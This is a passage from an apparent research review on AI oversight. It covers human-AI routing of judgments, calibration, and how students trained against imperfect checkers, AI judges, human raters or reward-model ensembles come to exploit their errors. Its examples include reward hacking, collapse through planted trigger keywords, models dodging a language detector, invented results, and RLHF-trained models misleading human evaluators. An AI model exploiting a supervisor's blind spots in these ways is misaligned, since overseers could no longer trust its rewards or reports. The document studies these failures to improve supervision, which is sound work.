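
A year later, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters judged whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. For others, they judged which of two replies a user had preferred, or answered questions that tested facts and reasoning. Three people from a pool of 416 recruited online answered each item without help. The AI raters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

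The people's most common answer was right on 62.5% of the items, and Sonnet's was right on 65.3%. The table divides the items by who was right.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the *opportunity*, Ω, because using the people's answer there would correct a mistake by the AI. They call the 15.5% the *risk*, R, because using the people's answer there would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If B is the share of items on which both are right, then

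AI accuracy = B + R,
human accuracy = B + Ω,
perfect router's accuracy = B + Ω + R.

A perfect router picks a correct answer whenever either the AI or the people give one. Its accuracy is higher than the AI's by Ω and higher than the people's by R, so its gain over the better source is the smaller of Ω and R. Here that gain is 12.7 points, which would raise accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.

This upper limit is very generous because it includes lucky guesses. If every item had two options and we replaced the people's answers with coin flips, half of Sonnet's mistakes would be corrected by luck. The opportunity would then be 17.4%, and a perfect router would reach about 83%, more than with the people. No real router could gain this much, because nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one in advance. Many of the items did have only two options, so some of the measured 12.7% is probably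 luck too.

A real router's net gain in accuracy is the share of items on which it replaces a wrong AI answer with a right human one, minus the share on which it replaces a right AI answer with a wrong human one. Sending a random half of the items to people would gain 6.35 points and lose 7.75, for a net loss of 1.4. To do better, the router has to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement.

### What the real routers gained

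Shi and colleagues tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence signal, a way of recalibrating it, and a pairing of people with an AI model. The signals included the AI's stated confidence and the agreement among five of its answers. Some routing rules picked the more confident source, human or AI, while others used a threshold on the AI's confidence or predicted from both confidence scores whether each source was right. Even with the best rule for each configuration, chosen in hindsight, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than always using the better single source.

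The comparison is strict, because a developer may not know in advance whether people or the AI will do better on a given dataset. Over all 3,163 test items, the best router for Sonnet and unaided people reached 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect router. Routing therefore helped slightly, but it achieved less than a tenth of the gain that a perfect router would have.

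Routing helped this pairing most on questions about facts that people can often find on the web, raising accuracy from 81.2% to 86.2%. This resembles the DeepMind result and suggests that the type of task explains part of the difference between the two studies.

### Why better calibration did not help

Developers can often fix overconfidence by recalibrating. A common method, *Platt scaling*, uses cases with known answers to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each confidence score into a probability. If a model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 and 60% of the time when it is 0.7, the curve maps those scores to about 0.8 and 0.6.

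A strictly increasing recalibration keeps answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot change the AUROC, as Grimbly (2026) points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. Recalibrating one source's confidence can change how it compares with another's, but it cannot show which of that source's equally confident answers are mistakes.

In Shi and colleagues' study, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. For people, agreement among the three raters had an AUROC of 0.64. Recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 4–9 percentage points across all datasets combined, but the gap within individual datasets remained at 14–18 points. Suppose a model gives every answer in two equally large datasets a confidence of 0.7, and is right on 90% of one and 50% of the other. Its combined accuracy is 70%, so it looks perfectly calibrated,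 but its confidence is 20 points off on each dataset.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with GPT-5-mini. Recalibration cut the gap from 18 points to between 5 and 8, depending on the method, but routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On three datasets about deception, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. The people in this study were also much less accurate than the AI, at 49.9%, which left less to gain from routing.

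Relying on confidence can even reduce accuracy. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examines groups of AI agents that use confidence to decide whose answer to accept. With Gemma models, choosing the most confident agent was 5.6 points less accurate than choosing at random in one setting and 11.2 points less accurate in another.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimated how many correct answers a model must withhold to reduce its errors when its confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, it would have to withhold about 39 right ones to remove 23 wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, near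 the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, the model would still have to discard about 28% of its correct answers.

Learning from labelled answers, as trust functions do, somewhat improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Shi and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to predict whether its own answers were right. On two safety-related datasets, its predictions had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement among five answers. A router also has to estimate whether people will be right, and a similar model trained to predict this reached an AUROC of only 0.61 across five datasets. None of the routers that Shi and colleagues built for Qwen consistently beat whichever was better, the model alone or the people alone.

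### Confident mistakes that no person sees

One of Shi and colleagues' routing rules compared the agreement among five AI answers with the agreement among three people, and used the AI's answer when the two were tied. If Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times, the rule kept that answer even when all three people gave the right one, because that counted as a tie. On unsafe tasks for a household robot, unanimous AI answers blocked 39 human corrections with Sonnet and 18 with Gemini.

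Such losses were concentrated in the tasks that matter most for safety. This rule and a router that read the question's content both missed about 59% of the corrections that people could have supplied on the three datasets about deception and unsafe actions, but only 3–4% on the other five. A threshold on Gemini's confidence did worse, sending 54 of the 3,163 test items to people and gaining 15 of the 418 available corrections.

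The share of mistakes made with high confidence varies a lot. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), on one test of AI judges, GPT-4.1 mini had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 14% of its errors. On another test the figure was 3%, but the model was that confident in only 28 of 350 judgments, so a developer could accept few of its verdicts without checking.

It also matters whether people do better than the AI when its confidence is low. Shi and colleagues looked at items where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed. When people and Sonnet disagreed on these items, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17 times on cultural knowledge questions, but people were right 11 times and Sonnet 17 times on reasoning puzzles. Low AI confidence is therefore a good reason to ask a person on only some tasks. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, people clearly did better than the AI on the sentences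 where its confidence was low.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Neither changed overall human accuracy much. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

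These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its three answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. The table compares these results with those of the two earlier studies, in percentage points.

| Help given | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
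|---|---|---|
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
| Two possible answers (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| Three possible answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The rows are not fully comparable because Jain's and Xu's teams measured individuals on cases where the AI was unsure, while Shi's team measured the majority answer of three people on all cases. But in all four rows, the help benefited people more when the AI was right.

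For routing, the losses matter more than the average. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Without help, people were right on 36.7% of those, so the opportunity, meaning the share of all items where Sonnet was wrong and people were right, was 12.7%. With the three answers, people were right on only 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong. That reduces the opportunity to about 7%, so even a perfect router would gain little more than half as much. A developer who checked only overall human accuracy would see a drop of less than one point.

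In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. The dataset labeled the report "not deceptive", and three unaided people agreed. Three other people saw Sonnet's possible answers, including an argument that the agent was hiding its real reasons. All three called the report deceptive, though with less confidence than the unaided people had. Sonnet's confidence was low enough for a threshold rule to send the item to people, so the router would have corrected this mistake if the raters were unaided, but not if they had seen Sonnet's answers.

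The comparison between assisted and unaided people is observational. Shi and colleagues collected the conditions in separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned people at random. The groups also differed in size. On the household-robot tasks, for example, 11 people worked unaided and 43 worked with the smaller questions. Some of the difference may come from who took part. But generally weaker raters would probably have done worse on every kind of item, whereas the assisted people did better when the AI was right, which is consistent with people adopting the AI's answers.

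Data cleaning also mattered. On the cultural questions, the program that parsed people's answers at first dropped 26% of the unaided responses because of their formatting, but almost none of the responses from people working with the smaller questions. Until the researchers corrected this error, it accounted for most of the apparent benefit of the smaller questions on that dataset.

Shi and colleagues measured how often people and the AI were right on the same fixed items, how well confidence ranked their answers, and how little the routers gained. They did not train a student against these raters. They infer that complementarity is a feasible engineering target from the size of the possible gain, but none of their routers came close to achieving it. They also suggest, but did not test, showing people evidence without a verdict, as Jain and colleagues did, or asking for a person's judgment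 before revealing the AI's. Their concern that assisted people would pass on a superhuman AI's mistakes is also a conjecture, since they say their experiments do not establish how people and such systems would work together.

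## What happens to a supervisor's accuracy when a student trains against it?

The routing experiments measured how well people and AI models judged a fixed set of items. During training, however, the student changes its answers in response to the supervisor's verdicts. Answers the supervisor approves become more common, including wrong ones it mistakes for correct. An accuracy figure from before training may therefore describe answers the student no longer gives.

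Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right. The supervisor approves every right answer and the 1% of wrong answers that fall in its blind spot, so 99% of the 505 approved answers are right. If training then moves half of the student's wrong answers into the blind spot, the supervisor approves 500 right answers and 250 wrong ones, and only 67% of the approved answers are right. This drop happens even though the student is no less accurate and the supervisor judges each kind of answer the same way as before.

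A developer can't see this problem in the approval rate. The supervisor approves a fraction a + (1 − a) × f of all answers, where a is the student's accuracy and f is the false acceptance rate. That fraction has risen from 50.5% to 75%. A developer who still believes f is 1% would conclude that the student is now right about 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

### How approval moves the errors

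Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting point has a known ideal solution. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If approved answers earn 1, rejected answers earn 0 and τ is about 0.22, the probability of an approved answer relative to a rejected one grows 99-fold. The formula includes the supervisor's verdict but not whether the answer is correct or what the student is aiming for, so the student's errors can shift toward ones the supervisor misses without any intent to deceive.

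The harm depends on whether the student can find the right answers. The table applies the formula to two students who both start at 50% accuracy. Student A is right half the time on every question. Student B is always right on half of the questions and never right on the other half.

| | Right | Wrong but approved | Wrong and rejected | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both students before training | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 99% |
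| Student A after training | 98% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Student B after training | 50% | 25% | 25% | 67% |

The false acceptance rate rises from 1% to 50% for both students, because training removes the mistakes that the supervisor catches and keeps the ones it misses. This is harmless for student A, since few mistakes remain. Student B has no right answers to the harder questions, so training can reinforce only the wrong answers that the supervisor approves.

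*RLSR* (2025) describes a case that resembles student A. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters judged its own solutions to integration problems, with false acceptance and false rejection rates of about 10%. Its accuracy improved during training, but its false acceptance rate gradually rose, mainly because it correctly rejected fewer wrong solutions.

The formula treats each question separately, but when a supervisor approves of a neural network's habit on a few questions, the habit can spread to many others. Some supervisor errors are therefore much more damaging than others.

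### An experiment with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The students solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question, and the experimenters compared every verdict with the ground truth.

Some of the planted errors were random, so the checker approved a wrong answer, or rejected a right one, with a fixed probability. Others were systematic and depended on a property of the answer, such as its format, a keyword or how close it came to the right number. The table shows the two main students' accuracy after training. Before training, Qwen's accuracy was 21% and OLMo's was 16%.

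| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 94% | Ideal |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82% | 87% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84% | 80% | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85% | 93% | Delayed |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right number | 69% | 54% | Plateau |
| Approves a keyword that goes with sound working | 64% | 54% | Plateau |
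| Approves a keyword that goes with bad working | 1% | 2% | Collapse |

In a delayed run, the student learns more slowly but ends up near the ideal accuracy. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls well below the ideal, and in a collapse it eventually falls. The boundaries between these outcomes are not sharp. For example, OLMo's 80% run with random rejections counts as a delay, but the student was still well short of 94% when training ended.

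Random errors do limited damage because right answers still earn more on average. If the checker approves every right answer and half of the wrong ones, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.5 on average. In general, the difference is

J = 1 − f − m,

where f is the false acceptance rate and m is the share of right answers that the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe a theoretical analysis in which a student keeps learning as long as J is positive, at a rate that shrinks with J. The student can't exploit random approvals, since no property of a wrong answer predicts whether the checker will approve it.

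A student can also learn to avoid systematic rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, so it initially rejected nearly all right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic.

Systematic approvals are worse. When the checker approved near misses, its false acceptance rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, a tenth of the way through training. Learning then nearly stopped because the algorithm compares the four answers to the same question. It gives each answer an *advantage* equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the checker approves one of the four, that answer has an advantage of 1.7 and the others −0.6. If it approves all four, every advantage is zero, and the student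 learns nothing from the question.

The students learned to insert the keywords, but they also learned the behavior that came with each one. One keyword came with correct step-by-step working, so accuracy still improved for a while. The other came with code that the student wrote but could not run, followed by a made-up result, so the checker's reward for that keyword trained the student to invent answers.

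### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses the checker approved, leaving only those on one side of the right number. This checker started with fewer false acceptances, but the students ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that one-sided approval systematically pushes the student to overestimate or underestimate.

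They also trained OLMo separately with 51 different three-word phrases, each of which made the checker approve any answer containing it. Two properties largely explained the results. One was how often the phrase appeared in the student's answers before training. The other was its *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the phrase would have under ground-truth rewards. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the student's other answers to the same questions. Four of the runs show the pattern:

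| Answers containing the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases were about equally common, but one led to a plateau and the other to a collapse. The last phrase had almost the same conditional advantage as the one that caused the collapse, but it was rarer, and the student learned to solve the sums without it. A developer could calculate a phrase's frequency and conditional advantage before training, but only with ground truth and only for a trigger they already know about.

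The same error can affect students differently. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never used the keyword that caused the collapse, so that error didn't harm it. But when the checker approved near misses, this student collapsed at almost every tolerance tested, whereas the two main students only plateaued. The error rate also mattered. When the checker approved the harmful keyword only 80% of the time, the error delayed learning instead of causing a collapse.

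When one training step in ten used the ground truth, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the faulty checker's false acceptance rate usually rose to 1, because the student learned to combine the trigger with correct working.

### Errors that nobody planted

The planted errors were simple and the task was narrow, so it matters whether ordinary AI judges show the same shift. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had approved. The model had to answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

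After training, the judge approved 94% of the student's answers, up from 72%, but the student's accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge approved 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%, and about 96% of right answers before and after. These figures imply that the share of approved answers that were right fell from about 28% to 21%, so by the end an approved answer was barely more likely to be right than the average answer. A fixed copy of the original judge also accepted far more of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the answers had changed, not just the judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, the judge's approval rate did not become inflated, and accuracy rose by three percentage points.

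The student's low accuracy was part of the cause. The gap between the approval rate and the student's accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so an accurate student can't exploit the judge much. When Zhou let the models reason step by step, they were right on 76–88% of the problems and the gap was only 9–13 points.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied how far such errors spread. Their students answered factual questions or said "I don't know", which earned half the reward of an approved answer. In one test, the grader approved 35% of wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule with no pattern to learn. After the student trained against it, the grader approved 83–85% of the student's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of those to new questions. The student had memorized individual wrong answers that earned approval.

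Errors about a recognizable kind of question did spread to new questions of that kind. A strict AI judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, a Llama model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it still knew most of them.

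To check the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on those 12 answers. The student's refusal rate on capitals of former states rose from 5% to 90%. The student also exaggerated differences in its judges' rejection rates. One judge rejected 84% of right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, but the student trained on it refused 89% of questions about former states and only 5% of those about present-day states. Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem.

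Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's review show the difference between errors a student can trigger and errors it can't. In Zhang's experiment with incomplete tests for computer programs, wrong approvals raised the training reward by about 8 points but did not become more common over 800 steps or change accuracy on new problems. By contrast, Li, Wu and Liu found that five of ten training runs against an AI judge of mathematics collapsed, mostly because the student learned to give empty answers that the judge approved.

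A stronger supervisor can help. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a student on medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly awarded credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a student, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also still consider it a hypothesis that checkers with access to a reference answer become less accurate as the student improves.

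### What happened with human evaluators

The best-known evidence about human supervisors comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the stories, the student chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and another from general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which was similar to how people checked code.

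The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each story answer and ten minutes for each program, and did not know whether it came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
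| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the increase. Evaluators also became more confident in wrong answers, more often reporting full confidence on the stories and 75% on the programs. The payment scheme discouraged them from reporting 50%, so these figures are not reliable probabilities, but they suggest that a confidence threshold chosen before training would have let through more wrong answers after training.

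*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported serious problems with the training. Neither story reward model saw the story, so neither could check an answer against it. The student saw only the beginning, which was too short to determine the right answer in 86–88% of cases. Much like student B, the student could therefore improve only by making its arguments more persuasive. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models' information intentionally, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

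Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer student and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the student was exploiting the reward. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward that had produced the rise from 42.9% to 58.5%. The original study therefore still shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but it is weak evidence that this happens when the student and the reward model have the information they need.

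*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction and made misleading language more common, including unverified claims and vague wording. It did not measure whether evaluators became worse at recognizing wrong answers. *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested AI models supervising stronger ones. When a second goal conflicted with the supervisor's, some of the student's misbehaviour fell in areas that the student understood and the supervisor did not. This share grew with the gap in ability between them.

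### Which estimates go stale?

If the supervisor stays the same, training the student doesn't change c(x, a), but any measure averaged over the student's answers can become outdated. These measures include overall accuracy, the false acceptance rate, AUROC, calibration and c(x).

The same goes for guaranteed thresholds, such as those of Geifman and El-Yaniv or Jung and colleagues. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robots' behaviour, warns that a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training. It recommends measuring the judge's errors on the student's behaviour at the start and the end.

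An estimate of c(x) can stay valid if the supervisor answers the question independently of the student. Zhou tested a judge that had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the student's. It approved 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to work out the answer again. Such a judge approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. This method works only if the supervisor can solve the problem and the answers can be compared exactly, which rules out many of the tasks where supervision is hardest.

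The supervisor gives a confidence for every new answer, but training the student can change how often answers with a given confidence are right. Suppose the supervisor in the first example gives a confidence of 0.95 to every answer it approves. Before training, 99% of those answers are right, and afterwards 67% are. A developer who recalibrates on a checked sample of current answers would correctly replace 0.95 with 0.67, but would still not know which approvals to discard.

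A trust function that examines the answer may do better, but it can fail on a new kind of mistake. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on the mistakes that emerged from their own training. Refitting a trust function on the student's current answers would adapt it to the shift if those answers come with ground truth and the function's inputs distinguish the new mistakes from right answers. A developer can refit a Dawid-Skene model without ground truth, but its estimates would be wrong if the supervisors share a blind spot, as in the earlier example of three supervisors.

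The checked sample also has to come from the questions the student is training on. In Yue and Vance's test with the arbitrary rule, a sample of new questions would have shown a false acceptance rate of about 35%, while the rate on the training questions was already above 80%. Developers need to refit the estimate often enough to catch a fast rise in false acceptances. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the false acceptance rate approached 100% within about 50 steps, so a developer who refitted the estimate every 100 steps would have found the problem only after the student had largely stopped learning.

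## Does disagreement among supervisors expose the errors a student finds?

A competence estimate fitted before training can become outdated as the student's answers change. Disagreement among several supervisors might track these changes better, since a developer can measure it on every new answer without knowing the ground truth. If the student finds an answer that fools one supervisor, the others may still score it low. A wide spread of scores would then be a sign of low competence on that answer, and the developer could reduce the reward.

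The supervisors are often an *ensemble*, a group of reward models trained for the same job. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), ensembles are the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, and the simplest kind contains models that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting values. These models are all trained on the same human preferences, so they should agree on familiar answers. They can differ more on unfamiliar answers because the data constrains them less there.

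Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, tested whether disagreement reveals errors in an ensemble of models that predict which of two responses is better, using synthetic preferences as the ground truth. They found that the variance of the predictions was an informative sign of error. It is only a rough guide because the models may agree on the wrong response, or disagree while their average prediction is right.

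### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

- mean: the average score
- worst case: the lowest score
- variance-penalized: the average score − λ × the variance of the scores

The setting λ determines how much disagreement costs. In this example it is 0.5.

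| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, fools one model | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bad, fools all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Under the mean rule, one fooled model is enough to put a bad answer ahead of the good one. The other two rules prevent this, but all three rank the last answer first.

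Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single formula,

R = −τ × log(average of e^(−r/τ)),

where r is a model's score and τ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. As τ grows, R approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks towards zero, R approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, R is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, so a λ of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of 1.

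For the answer that fools one model, the formula gives 0.71 when τ is 1. The variance-penalized rule gives 0.2, which is lower than any of the five scores, because the outlier makes the scores far from normally distributed. The penalty is also noisy, since the variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues' work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains the best student.

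### What the judges' scores cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors disagreement can detect. After putting the judges on a common scale, they write judge j's score for an answer as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is the judge's general leniency on that question, and eⱼ is the judge's error on that answer. The error can have two parts, eⱼ = c + uⱼ. All the judges share c, while uⱼ belongs to one judge. If these parts are independent, average zero and have the same variance for each judge, then for J equally lenient judges

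variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,
expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between a judge's score and the panel's mean. Adding judges reduces the judge-specific part of the error in that mean, but not the *shared error*. Disagreement contains only the judge-specific part, so judges can disagree widely while their mean is accurate, or agree closely on a score that is far too high.

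A cleverer calculation on the same scores can't solve this problem. Take any function h of the question and answer that averages zero over the possible answers, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

q′ = q + h and e′ⱼ = eⱼ − h, so
q′ + bⱼ + e′ⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ = rⱼ.

Suppose every judge scores long answers one point higher than short ones. Long answers may really be a point better, or the two kinds may be equally good and every judge may overrate length. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use them to determine which explanation is right. This problem does not arise in the worker models because they assume that errors are independent. Without such an assumption, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel.

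### How many judges is a panel worth?

If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of J judges reduces the variance of the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. This is the *effective number of judges*. For five judges with a correlation of 0.6, it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

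Real panels also provide far fewer independent votes than they have judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, and these were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still did better than any one of its judges.

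Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured each model's errors against another reward model instead of the truth. When the reference model misjudges an answer, all four appear to share an error in the opposite direction. Measuring errors against two references with unrelated mistakes would remove this distortion, but good references are hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

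### What a search can exploit

Shared error does more damage when a student searches for high scores. The simplest search is *best-of-K*, in which a model writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. This favours overrated answers as well as good ones.

Afrin and Shihab bound how far the chosen answer is overrated. Let v be the variance of the panel's average error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Apart from a constant for the panel's leniency on the question, which doesn't affect the choice, the expected overrating is at most

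√(2v log K),

where log is the natural logarithm. The chosen answer can't be overrated by more than the largest of the K errors z₁, …, z_K, and for any positive number t,

E[max z] ≤ (1/t) × log(Σ E[e^(t·z)]) ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound. The table lists the bound for several panels, in units of one judge's standard deviation.

| Panel | v | Bound for K = 16 | Bound for K = 1,024 |
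|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Five judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.68 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Five independent judges | 0.20 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The bound on overrating is higher for five correlated judges facing 1,024 answers than for one judge facing 16, so a longer search can more than cancel the benefit of four extra judges. The true overrating is usually smaller than the bound. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, with up to eight judges and 32 answers, the average overrating never exceeded 56% of the bound.

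The bound also covers an adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, but only under a strict condition. Given the search's history so far, the panel's error on the next answer must still average zero and have no more spread than v allows. Training can easily violate this condition. If polished wrong answers earn high scores early on, the student writes more of them, and the panel's expected error on the student's next answer is then above zero. The bound is therefore much better suited to choosing among a fixed model's answers than to training a student. Afrin and Shihab exclude training in which the condition fails.

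### The first tests of reward model ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in 2023, treating a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seed.

The ensembles were meant to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a student earns more reward by exploiting the supervisor's errors without giving better answers. In best-of-K selection with up to 12,500 answers, true quality did not decline as the search grew under the worst-case and variance-penalized rules, but it did under the mean rule when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles reached true scores up to about 75% higher than the average for single reward models.

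Reward hacking was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting point. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which also lowered the student's final quality.

These results probably overstate the benefit of ensembles, because the added label errors were random. If human raters had all favoured long answers, all five reward models could have learned the same bias.

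Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and varied the models more. They trained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate. But the answer that one reward model scored highest out of many got a much lower score from reward models built on a different language model. Reward models built on the same language model tended to overrate it too.

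Disagreement among the reward models also increased as a student trained on their rewards, as a developer would want from a warning signal. Ensembles built on five different language models resisted reward hacking better than ensembles built on one language model, and both did better than a single reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors. Students wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for overall quality. Chat assistants overused formulaic answers. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't respond to the user.

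A larger ensemble would not necessarily have helped. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, a student trained on its average score approaches the student that would result from training on the average reward of all such models. If that average is unbiased, the loss of true reward with n models shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Otherwise, the student learns the bias no matter how many models the developer adds.

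### Do penalties for uncertainty work?

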